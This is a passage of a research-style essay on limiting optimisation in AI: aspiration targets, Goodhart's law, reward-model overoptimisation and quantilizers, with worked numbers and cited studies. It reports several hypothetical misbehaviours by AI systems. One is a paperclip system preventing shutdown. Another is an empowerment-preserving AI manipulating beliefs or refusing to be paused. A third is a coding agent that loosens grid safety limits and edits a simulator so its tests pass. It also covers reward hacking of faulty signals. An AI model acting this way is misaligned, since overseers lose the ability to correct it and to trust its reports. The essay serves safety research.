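The intern's explanation for these results applies well beyond small grids. A maximiser only needs to know which action is best, while an agent with a target needs to know how much each action is worth.

Suppose the four orchard plans yield 60, 110, 180 and 400 apples in expectation, as before, but the robot estimates exactly half of each. A maximiser still ranks the plans correctly and still picks the neighbour's orchard. An aspiration-based robot with a target of 100 should mix the first two plans. But it estimates that the ladders yield 90 apples and the neighbour's orchard 200, so it mixes those two, at odds of ten to one in favour of the ladders. It brings in 200 apples on average instead of 100, and it strips the neighbour's orchard one day in eleven.

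A maximiser can choose the wrong plan if its estimation errors differ from plan to plan, and in a long task its ranking of the first action depends on estimates of everything that follows. But errors don't affect its choice if the best plan still ranks first, whereas almost any error moves an aspiration-based agent off its target. This handicap means more training, as in the boat race, where the agents' behaviour had settled long before their estimates were accurate enough for rescaling. How much more is uncertain, since the evidence comes from one short project, and Dima and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which learning with a single metric looked viable.

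The handicap matters less when the agent can see its running total. A robot that has to bring in or take away 100 apples can count them and stop, however bad its forecasts are. The agent needs accurate forecasts when the result arrives late or all at once, as with a dose of fertiliser whose effect nobody sees until harvest.

Designers can also measure what a given target actually delivers. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for a learned policy that takes two targets as input, one for reward and one for a safety cost. Because the policy may miss its targets, the method tries out pairs of targets, estimates statistically what untried pairs would lead to, and moves on only to pairs that very probably keep the safety cost within its limit. Among these it looks for the pair that brings the most reward, so the system as a whole still maximises, subject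 to a safety limit. The same kind of calibration could help an agent that only has to hit a target.

### Right on average, wrong every time

Even an agent that meets its target perfectly may do so in a terrible way. The easiest way to meet any feasible target is to toss a weighted coin at the start and then, depending on the result, either maximise or minimise for the whole task. The project's own example is an AI system asked to restore the pre-industrial climate, which could choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with odds that give the right average temperature.

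The project uses the slack to choose among the policies that meet the target, applying further criteria such as keeping the total from varying much or avoiding extreme actions. Such criteria are hard to write. In one of the project's examples, an agent has a week to come home with 14 apples and can pick or eat at most six a day. Under a rule to avoid targets near the ends of the range it could still reach, the agent picked six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third, then did nothing for the rest of the week. Under a rule to avoid large daily harvests, it did nothing for four days and then had to pick two, six and six. With both rules combined, it still picked six on the first day.

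Both rules failed because they covered only the next step. Dima and colleagues propose measures that cover the whole future. One of them, disordering potential, is how unpredictable the agent could make its surroundings, whether through malfunction or on purpose. They advise against strictly minimising any of these measures, since a safety score can be as incomplete as any other score. They suggest that the agent instead choose actions at random, with higher probability for those that look safer.

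A critic of the project raised a different worry, about a system that has to make only a few trillion paperclips. People who learned of this goal would shut the system down, so its surest way of meeting the target might be to make sure first that people couldn't interfere. The project replied that aspirations may be necessary for a safe design but are not enough. A system should also refuse a task that conflicts so plainly with what other people want, and for the most powerful systems, something like a human jury might have to approve each plan.

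Giving an agent a target number of paperclips removes its incentive to make ever more of them, but its safety then depends on the criteria for choosing among acceptable plans and on people turning down bad tasks. A modest target helps only if there are harmless ways to meet it and the criteria lead the agent to choose one of them.

Two later papers develop a criterion that might do this. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a measure of how well people can achieve a wide range of possible goals, so that an AI system can protect this ability without knowing which goals they have. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) examines how a system with such an objective would behave. It might manipulate people's beliefs as a side effect, and it would sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it. Both papers return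 to a quantity where more is better, so they offer a possible safety criterion for aspiration-based agents rather than a new version of them.

### Why the guarantee does not cover language models

The project requires programmers to write the decision rule themselves and keep it separate from the agent's knowledge of the world, because a rule that emerges from training might maximise something, and nobody could check. This excludes any agent that consists of a single large trained network, including a language model acting on its own. A user can tell a language model to aim for 100 apples, but nothing in its design makes it calculate ranges or pass targets from one step to the next, so the proof doesn't apply.

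A language model could still be one part of an aspiration-based agent, predicting what each action would lead to while ordinary code chose the action. The guarantee would be only as reliable as the predicted probabilities, and if the model consistently underestimated the results, the agent would overshoot like the robot in the orchard. The project's experiments so far involve small grids, bandit problems and randomly generated tasks. The corrected version of the paper by Dima and colleagues, from February 2025, still lists learning in more complex environments as future work.

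## When pushing harder on an imperfect metric makes things worse

Step 2 of the argument for weakness is that a lower score means worse results for the designers. This holds if the metric has no errors that hard selection can exploit, which was the assumption behind the calculations of lost score. Real metrics have errors, and whether step 2 still holds depends on the kind of error.

### Errors that leave the maximiser ahead

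Suppose a system compares 1,000 options by a proxy that equals each option's true value (its worth by the designers' real standards) plus a random error. True values and errors are independent, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A maximiser picks the option with the highest proxy score, which averages about 4.6. Because true values and errors vary equally, an option's expected true value is half its proxy score, or about 2.3 for the maximiser's pick. A random pick from the top 10% by proxy score averages 2.5 on the proxy and 1.2 in true value.

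Step 2 holds here because the system with the higher score also does better. Further selection keeps helping, and the best of a million options has an expected true value of about 3.4.

The maximiser still gets only half of what the score predicted. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this kind of disappointment. In its simplest example, three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 and gets 0. The disappointment grows with the number of options, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) explains, and with 30 worthless options it is about 2.0.

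The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the chooser finds the best option 98% of the time. These numbers come from a correction that Smith and Winkler issued in 2007, after a mistake in their simulation had understated the disappointment (0.22 instead of 0.54 in the first case).

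Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and to shrink unreliable estimates more. With 1,000 equally reliable scores, this means halving them all, which removes the disappointment but does not change the ranking or the choice. When reliability varies, the choice can change. An option that scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 1 shrinks to 1.5, while one that scores 2.5 with an error of standard deviation 0.5 shrinks only to 2.0 and becomes the better choice.

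If a metric's scores are properly corrected for error, maximising the corrected score does at least as well on average as any other rule that uses the same information. Errors in a metric are therefore a reason not to maximise its uncorrected scores, but they are not a reason to avoid maximising altogether. A proper correction requires knowing how the errors are distributed among the very highest scores, where designers usually have the least data.

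### Goodhart's law

People usually discuss the harm from taking scores at face value as Goodhart's law, an idea from economics. Its best-known wording, by Marilyn Strathern in 1997, is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it, and the orchard has an example of each.

- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. If the robot's harvest forecasts are noisy, the plan with the highest forecast will probably fall short of it.
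- Extremal: a relation that holds for ordinary scores breaks down for extreme ones. On most days more apples mean a happier farmer, but a harvest of 400 means that the robot has stripped the neighbour's orchard.
- Causal: the metric goes along with the goal without producing it. A heavy basket usually means a good harvest, but soaking the basket in water brings in no more apples.
- Adversarial: someone with other aims games the metric. Pickers whom the farmer pays by the apple may carry the same apples past the counter twice.

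The example with 1,000 options and normal errors is purely regressional, and the maximiser got less than its estimate but still came out ahead. Regression to the mean alone is therefore not enough to make step 2 fail.

### When a few errors are enormous

It can fail because of rare, very large errors. Suppose the options and errors are the same as before, except that one option in 1,000 also has a glitch that adds anywhere from a hundred to many thousands to its score. Good and bad options are equally likely to have one. If any option in the comparison has a glitch, the maximiser picks the option with the largest glitch, and that option's true value averages 0, the same as an option picked at random.

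| Options compared | Expected true value of the top scorer, no glitches | Expected true value of the top scorer, with glitches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

When some options have glitches, the best number to compare is about 130. Beyond that, the proxy score keeps rising while the true value falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. A random pick from the top 10% of a large set still has an average true value of 1.2, because only about one in a hundred of those options has a glitch. With 1,000 options, this random pick has a higher average true value than the maximiser's choice.

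Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy as true value plus error and show that the effect of extreme selection on true value depends on whether the error has a heavy tail. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as the Pareto distribution but not the bell curve, the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

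Suppose an option has a very high score, where the score is its true value plus an error. If value and error both follow bell curves, the most likely explanation is that both are fairly high, since one extremely rare result is less likely than two moderately rare ones. If the error has a heavy tail, the most likely explanation is a single very large error, and the score is then almost no guide to the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of options scoring above a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and its tail is thin enough, the expected true value instead grows without limit, provided that true values have no upper limit.

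A satisficer could be described as choosing at random among the options that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold recovers most of the score it would otherwise lose, but if the metric's errors are heavy-tailed, the extra score may be entirely error. In that case, a satisficer with a very high threshold does no better than a maximiser.

The same reasoning favours maximising when the true values have a heavier tail than the errors in measuring them. If a few start-ups are worth thousands of times more than the rest, and an investor's estimates are rarely off by nearly that much, an extremely high estimate is probably right.

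### Why staying close to a trusted model may not help

Developers often train a language model to maximise the score from a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. From that score they subtract a penalty, usually a multiple of the KL divergence, which measures how much the trained model's probabilities for answers differ from those of the base model it started from. The divergence is 0 if the two models give every answer with the same probability, and about 2.3 if the trained model gives only the best tenth of the base model's answers.

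Kwa and colleagues prove that a penalty on KL divergence from the base model can fail to prevent the damage from heavy-tailed errors, because a model can earn an enormous average reward while hardly diverging at all. Suppose the errors in the base model's answers have a Pareto tail, so that the chance of an error above x is x^−2. An error above 10,000 has a chance of one in 100 million, and such errors average 20,000. A new model that produces them once in 1,000 answers, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises its average reward by about 20 with a KL divergence of only about 0.01. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers, the gain is still about 20 and the divergence falls to about 0.00015. If the errors followed a standard normal distribution, raising the average by 20 would take a divergence of 200.

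Nearly all of the new model's answers are no different from the base model's, so users are no better off, even though the reward is huge.

This proves that such models exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow, which could still bring real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level. Once rare hacks provide most of the reward, a system with a fixed divergence can gain more reward by making the hacks more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

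To test whether reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings with each of two open-source reward models, and used the larger one to score 16,000 strings written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except in one ambiguous plot. They also searched for strings with exceptionally high scores. A model that output the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but gain only about 0.02 in reward, so exploiting that string would not be worthwhile. The evidence covers only two fairly small reward models, and no search could cover all of the more than 10^2000 possible strings.

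Designers can also remove a heavy tail by capping the score. This is safe if very high scores are mostly error. But a share-trading system scored on capped profits would have no incentive to seek the largest gains or avoid the largest losses, which may matter most to its owner.

#### Errors that depend on the option

Even when errors have thin tails, pushing harder on a metric can make things worse if the size of the error depends on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a standard normal distribution. The metric is exact for options worth less than −1 or more than 1. For the mediocre options in between, it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error has a thin tail and averages 0 at every true value, so the metric seems reasonable.

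Options that score above 1 have an average true value of about 0.74. For options that score above 4, the average is only 0.32, because mediocre options with lucky errors outnumber outstanding ones by more than 500 to one. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit for extremely high thresholds. By the same calculation it should be 1, the top of the noisy range, but their point stands, because the true value stops growing however high the threshold is set. They suspect that such a link between error and value explains why language models can get worse when trained heavily on reward models whose scores look well behaved.

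### When the metric leaves something out

The orchard robot does harm even without any random error in its count, because its goal leaves out the neighbour. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this kind of omission. In its model, people care about several goods that compete for limited resources, and the system's metric covers only some of them.

Their example is a recommendation system with four goods: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true objective is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The metric includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose those two start at 1 and the other two at 7, and the system shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first.

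| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Metric | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| Maximum | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first both columns rise, because the system is improving neglected goods with little loss to plentiful ones. After the halfway point, every further gain in the metric lowers the true objective. The last step raises the metric by 0.14 and lowers the true objective by almost 2, which leaves the maximiser with a worse true score than it started with. A system that aims for a metric of 10 along this path gets the best result available.

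Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the maximiser settles on a final state, every omitted good is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the system could reduce one of those goods further and use the freed resources to raise its score. This need not be disastrous, since the minimum may be tolerable, as it is in the table. But maximising any metric that omits a good eventually pushes the true objective below any given level if two further conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad, which is typical when each good brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted good must be able to fall far enough.

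The result depends on the goods competing with each other. A Go program that maximises its chance of winning does not reduce anything else its designers care about during the game. A robot that finds a faster route between the trees may bring in more apples and still leave the neighbour alone. But once the system has used up improvements like this, it can increase the measured good only by reducing others.

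One way to keep a maximiser and avoid the loss is to stop the system from changing the omitted goods at all, so that every gain in the metric is a real gain. This is hard if nobody has a list of what the metric omits. Another way is to revise the metric regularly. In the recommendation example, a unit of resources initially does seven times as much good in revenue as in diversity, so a metric based on revenue and engagement is the right one at first. At the halfway point the returns are equal, and a designer who checks will stop or change the metric. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining both methods leads to the best possible state.

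Used alone, the second method works only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people check it. If the system might destroy a great deal of something valuable that the metric omits for a tiny gain in score, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once. The designers must also remain able to change the metric, which a capable maximiser might have reason to prevent.

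A metric can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a metric that is accurate except for a small reward on a stepping stone towards the real goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of M, but the system must then wait before it can try again. Staying on the stepping stone earns M/20 at every step. If the wait lasts about 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal earns only about M/1,000 per step, so a maximiser of average reward stays on the stepping stone forever, even though the mistaken reward is only a twentieth of the real one.

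### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that to write a metric without harmful omissions for a very capable maximiser, designers would need to specify far more than anyone could. They consider a system that has full knowledge of how the world works and maximises a metric that judges only outcomes and that the designer fixes in advance.

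Marklund and colleagues compare such a system with two baselines. The first is an uninformed policy, which knows nothing about the world or about what people want. An untrained humanoid robot, for instance, sends random signals to its joints, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is an uninformed reward function, an arbitrary goal given to a system that understands the world perfectly. That system would rearrange the world to suit its goal, probably with terrible results. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold somewhere between these two baselines.

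They then prove a lower limit on the information about people's wishes that the metric must contain if the maximiser is to stay above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here p is the attainability of the easiest outcome to bring about, meaning the chance that a capable system aiming for that outcome could achieve it, averaged over the ways the world might turn out. D is a KL divergence that grows with the gap between the safety threshold and the value that an arbitrary goal achieves. It roughly reflects the information needed to pick out one safe outcome.

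A toy case shows where 1/p comes from. Each possible outcome independently has a tiny probability of being safe. The outcomes are divided at random into L groups, only one of which turns out to be attainable, and the designer has to choose the metric without knowing which. The maximiser takes the highest-scoring outcome in the attainable group, so the designer needs a metric that ranks a safe outcome highest in most of the L groups.

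If there are a million groups, one outcome in a million is safe, and the system must be safe at least half the time, then D is about 9 bits and the metric must contain at least 9 million bits. A yes-or-no judgement provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 9 million judgements, which is a lot of work but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for a coding agent that runs a company's software. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are guesses, and the practical conclusion depends on them.

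#### Are outcomes really independent?

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict another. This can't be literally true, because two futures that differ by one character in a log file are about equally good, and a person who learns that one blackout is bad can infer that the next one is bad too.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known categories whose members are all equally good. Different categories are still independent, and the same formula holds, except that p is now the chance of reaching the easiest category instead of the easiest single outcome. They argue that p could remain tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

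That argument works only if the attainability of outcomes within a category is almost perfectly correlated. Suppose a category contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If they are all attainable or all unattainable together, the category's chance is also one in a million, and the factor 1/p is a million. If their chances are independent, at least one is attainable 63% of the time, and 1/p is about 1.6. If D is 9 bits, the requirement falls from 9 million bits to about 14. Broad categories such as "the power grid works and nobody has tampered with its safety limits" can probably be reached by many different routes, and a capable system could nearly always find one.

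But no one gives the system a correct list of categories. A reward model has to learn which outcomes are alike, and a maximiser will favour outcomes that the reward model has wrongly grouped with good ones. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent whose score depends on the number of power cuts and on passing simulated tests. Most cuts come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the grid's safety limits and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers can rule out each trick once they have thought of it, but there may be too many to list. So the theorem gives a precise reason why a fixed metric might fail when a very capable system maximises it, but it doesn't establish how much information a realistic metric would need.

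The proof also assumes that arbitrary goals lead to much worse results than random behaviour. This is plausible for a system with nearly unlimited power over its surroundings, but less plausible for weaker ones. Marklund and colleagues observe that most reward hacking in the earlier literature was benign.

#### The "Goldilocks" theorem

Marklund and colleagues also prove a result in favour of limited optimisation, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The system starts from the best uninformed policies, and a KL penalty keeps it close to them, so lowering the penalty increases the optimisation pressure. The theorem applies if these policies sometimes differ in how well they serve the designer. However little information the metric may contain, some combination of metric and pressure then does better in expectation than no optimisation.

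The proof uses a metric equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. As the pressure rises from 0, the true value at first increases at a rate equal to that multiple times the variance of true value among the starting policies. If the multiple is 0.01 and the standard deviation of true value is 0.1, the rate is 0.0001 per unit of pressure, on a scale where rewards run from −1 to 1.

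A positive rate at the start proves that there is some gain, but it doesn't determine how large the gain gets before it starts to shrink. The theorem also covers a metric chosen for the proof rather than one a designer already has. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that the right constraint "yields valuable outcomes". A designer who wants to know whether limited optimisation is worthwhile has to measure the gain.

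### Nobody knows the turning point in advance

Maier and colleagues argue that developers cannot locate the point where optimisation becomes harmful before they reach it, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimisation. The glitch example supports the first claim. Someone who examined 50 options at random would have a 95% chance of finding no glitch, and so would see no reason to stop at 130. If glitches were ten times rarer, the best number of options to compare would be about 900.

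The same uncertainty makes it hard to choose the limit. A designer who cautiously compares only ten options gets 1.1 instead of 1.6. Measuring the true objective as the pressure rises is a better guide, and researchers have done this with game-playing agents and language models, but it works only where the harm is visible early and small enough to survive. Maier and colleagues also consider it plausible that, by default, strong optimisation eventually makes the true objective fall as the metric rises, and they warn that the fall can be unlimited. An unlimited fall requires something worse than heavy-tailed errors that are independent of the true value, because those only bring the result back to the average. One possible cause is a metric that omits goods the system can destroy.

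### Which approach does best, and when

- Maximising does best if the errors are independent of the true value and have thin tails, and the metric omits nothing that competes with it.
- Maximising also does best if the true values have a much heavier tail than the errors, or if the designers know the errors well enough to correct for them.
- Maximising an incomplete metric can still work if people revise it before the omitted goods run low and the system cannot prevent them.
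- Partial optimisation does best if fairly high scores are informative but the very highest come mostly from errors.
- Partial optimisation does best if the omitted goods are plentiful at first and become scarce as the system pushes on, provided that it stops in time.
- No optimisation does best if the metric contains no information about the true objective, since selecting by it then costs effort and may do harm.
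- No optimisation does best if the starting point is already well balanced, so that every gain in the metric costs more elsewhere.
- No optimisation is better than a capable maximiser if most of what that maximiser could bring about is catastrophic and the metric contains too little information to avoid it. Light optimisation may be better still, by an unknown amount.

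## Quantilizers: choosing at random among the better options

A designer who doesn't know where a metric goes wrong can still limit the harm its errors do by using Taylor's quantilizer.

### How a quantilizer chooses

A q-quantilizer ranks the actions in the base distribution by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q and draws one of them at random. The fraction is a share of probability, not of the number of actions, so an action that people take often fills more of it than one they rarely take. With q = 1, the system imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions the base distribution contains.

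Suppose human pickers in the orchard harvest the nearest trees on 50% of days, pick the low branches on 38%, bring ladders on 11.9% and strip the neighbour's orchard on 0.1%.

| System | Nearest trees | Low branches | Ladders | Neighbour's orchard | Average harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pickers (q = 1) | 50% | 38% | 11.9% | 0.1% | 94 |
| q = 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1% | 182 |
| q = 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% | 202 |
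| q = 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 400 |

With q = 0.1, the robot nearly doubles the pickers' harvest, but it raids the neighbour one day in 100 instead of one day in 1,000. With q = 0.001, it raids every day, like the maximiser.

### Why the hidden cost is limited

The hidden cost of an action is how much its proxy score overstates its value to the designers. Taylor's guarantee assumes that this cost is never negative, so no action can turn out better than its score.

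The proof takes two steps. First, the quantilizer stretches the top fraction q of the base distribution to fill the whole, which multiplies each probability by 1/q. An action on the boundary, such as the ladders at q = 0.1, gets only the probability that is left over. So if D(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. Second, expected cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost c(a), and no term in that sum has grown by more than a factor of 1/q:

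Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

A 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the expected hidden harm of the trusted base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. To calculate these limits, the designer needs to know the base distribution's average harm, but not which actions are harmful.

The system can also work without a list of all possible actions, by drawing 1,000 actions from the base distribution and picking one of the 100 best at random. The tenfold limit still holds, because there are 1,000 draws and each has at most a one in 100 chance of being the final choice. Developers often use a similar method with language models, keeping the best of n draws. By the same reasoning, this makes an action at most n times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

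Suppose human demonstrators have an average score of 0.5 and an average hidden harm of 0.02. Their top 10% by score averages 0.9, and their top 1% averages 0.98.

| System | Average score | Highest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| q = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| q = 0.01 | 0.98 | 2 | −1.02 |

The last row describes a worst case, in which the highest-scoring 1 in 100 demonstrations each have a hidden cost of 2. A 0.01-quantilizer then picks one of these actions every time, and a 0.1-quantilizer picks one a tenth of the time. If hidden cost were unrelated to score, the average hidden cost would be only 0.02 for all three systems, and the 0.01-quantilizer would do best, with 0.96.

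A designer who wants the highest guarantee has to balance the two effects. If the demonstrators' scores are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction q averages 1 − q/2, and the guarantee is 1 − q/2 − 0.02/q. It peaks at 0.8, when q = 0.2. If the hidden harm were 100 times smaller, the best q would be 0.02 and the guarantee would be 0.98. The system can therefore safely select more strictly when the designer has more reason to trust the demonstrators.

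### Why no other rule guarantees more

Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same limit on worst-case expected cost can get a higher expected score than a quantilizer. Suppose that a strategy's largest increase is to make one action ten times as likely as the base distribution does. If all of the hidden cost comes from that action, the strategy's expected cost is also ten times as high, so its worst case is no better than that of a 0.1-quantilizer. Its score can't be higher either, because the highest score under a tenfold limit comes from making the best actions ten times as likely and dropping the rest, which is what the quantilizer does.

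A strategy that takes an action the demonstrators never take has no guarantee, because their behaviour gives no information about that action's hidden cost. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, applies this to the common practice of maximising a weighted sum of score and similarity to demonstrations. Such a system may settle on a single action. If actions vary continuously, as with the force on a robot's joint, the probability that a demonstrator takes exactly that action is zero, and the possible loss is unlimited.

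A quantilizer limits how much more often any single answer can be given than under the base model. A penalty on KL divergence doesn't, because KL divergence averages the change over all answers, so a huge change in a few rare ones barely raises it. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, a model with a divergence of only 0.01 gave certain answers 100,000 times as often as the base model. A 0.1-quantilizer can have a divergence of up to 2.3, but it gives no answer more than ten times as often as the base model.

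### When hidden effects can also be good

An action can also be better than its score. A picker who stops to prop up broken branches brings in fewer apples, but the farmer is glad of the help. A quantilizer that ranks actions by the number of apples picked will exclude this behaviour along with laziness.

Carey extends Taylor's analysis to such cases. Here, an action's true value is its score plus a hidden effect, which can be positive or negative. All we know about the demonstrators is that their average hidden effect is no worse than −k. The strategy with the best guarantee depends on the limits on the hidden effect. The table applies Carey's theorems to the running example, where k is 0.02 and the highest possible score is 1.

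| Possible hidden effects | Imitation | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | 0.48 | 0.7 | No guarantee |
| Never above 0.1 | 0.48 | −0.2 | No guarantee |
| Never below −0.3, no upper limit | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Never below −0.6, no upper limit | 0.48 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| No limits | 0.48 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The first row is Taylor's case. The maximiser has no guarantee there if it takes an action the demonstrators never take.

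In the second row, the average can conceal large hidden losses. The demonstrators' average hidden effect of −0.02 could come from +0.1 in 90% of their actions and −1.1 in the other 10%. If that 10% has the highest scores, the quantilizer always gets −1.1. A less selective quantilizer can still beat imitation. If scores are evenly spread, one that keeps about the top half of actions guarantees 0.61.

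If hidden effects have a lower limit but no upper one, quantilizing is never the best choice. The ordinary demonstrations could have such large hidden benefits that every high-scoring action could have the worst allowed effect, so selecting gently gives no protection. The designer should either maximise the score and accept the limited loss, or imitate the demonstrators. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, any departure from the demonstrators' behaviour could give up something enormously valuable or cause enormous harm, and only imitation has a guarantee.

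The quantilizer's guarantee is therefore most useful for narrow tasks. People must have written each important consideration into the metric or respected it in their demonstrations, and their low-scoring behaviour must not do much good that the metric leaves out. A season of apple picking might meet these conditions, but running a country's economy would not, because nobody could set an upper limit on the good an ordinary decision might do.

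### A test with a faulty reward signal

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues study agents whose reward signal is wrong in some situations. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They prove that no agent can do well without assumptions about the faults. Without such assumptions, the robot can't rule out that the shower reading is right and the reward for baking cakes is wrong.

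Their quantilizer explores every situation, or state, then picks one at random from those where the observed reward reaches a threshold, goes there and stays. Its base distribution is therefore uniform over states and does not draw on human behaviour.

This design has a strong guarantee if good states far outnumber faulty ones. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, at most one state in 1,000 is faulty, and for any threshold t, at least a fraction 1 − t of the states have a true reward of t or more. With a threshold of 0.968, at least 3.2% of states pass and at most 0.1% are faulty, so the robot picks a faulty one at most about one time in 32. Its average true reward is therefore at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94.

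Under the same conditions, an agent that maximises observed reward can end up with almost nothing. So can one that knows about the possible faults and maximises its best estimate of the true reward. This is consistent with the earlier result that maximising a properly corrected score does at least as well as any other rule. That result concerns the average outcome for an agent whose beliefs about the errors are accurate, while Everitt and colleagues consider the worst environment the agent could face. Choosing at random helps in the worst case because the agent won't end up in the same faulty state every time.

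They tested this on a five-by-five grid. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and every empty tile was worth 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times, for a million steps each time. The table gives the average true reward per step for Q-learning, for a softmax version that chooses actions at random but favours those that look more rewarding, and for quantilizers with three thresholds.

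| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, 0.2 | Quantilizer, 0.5 | Quantilizer, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning averaged 0.92 in observed reward, about the same as the quantilizers, which averaged between 0.84 and 0.98. But with four goal tiles, the quantilizers earned roughly 70 to 80 times as much true reward, because Q-learning found the faulty tile and stayed there. Q-learning earned less true reward than an agent standing on a random tile, which would average 0.13 with one goal tile and 0.22 with four.

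Step 2 of the argument for weakness clearly fails here, although the grid was built to make it fail. The results also varied widely between runs, because a quantilizer that chooses the faulty tile stays on it. With four goal tiles and one faulty one, it should choose a goal tile four times in five and average 0.72, which is close to what the experiment found. With one of each, it should average 0.45, but at a threshold of 0.8 it averaged only 0.05. In principle all three thresholds allow the same tiles, since no tile gives a reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so the differences in the first row probably come from how the agents learned.

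Most tasks don't allow an agent to collect reward by standing still. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a more general version that chooses among whole policies. They make sure that the candidate policies get their reward from different states, because otherwise the agent might choose at random among many policies that all get it from the same one. They consider this version unsuitable for practical use because it has to evaluate every fixed policy. In the boat race game CoastRunners, going in circles scored only about 20% more than winning, and they speculate that a quantilizer would probably have to accept a score about that much lower to include a wide range of winning policies.

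### Tests with human demonstrations

Carey's experiments are closer to Taylor's proposal because the base distribution comes from people. He adapted three standard test environments so that they gave the agent a proxy objective, and he also measured the true objective.

- In Mountain Car, the true objective is to drive a car out of a valley to a finish line as fast as possible. The proxy rewards being far to the right at each moment, so a maximiser parks on the right-hand hill and never finishes. There were 901 demonstrations.
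- In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should stay up and move forward. The proxy is how far it leans forward at the ankle, and a maximiser leans until it falls over. There were 3,835 demonstrations.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game score. The true objective subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely and earns points. There were 380 demonstrations from a public dataset.

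To build quantilizers, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score and trained networks to imitate only the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1%. He compared these networks with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

The maximisers got high proxy scores but low true scores in all three environments, and the quantilizers beat them on the true objective in each. Only the 1% quantilizer in Hopper was clearly better than plain imitation. The less selective quantilizers hardly improved on imitation there, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in Carey's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore true of the maximisers but not of imitation.

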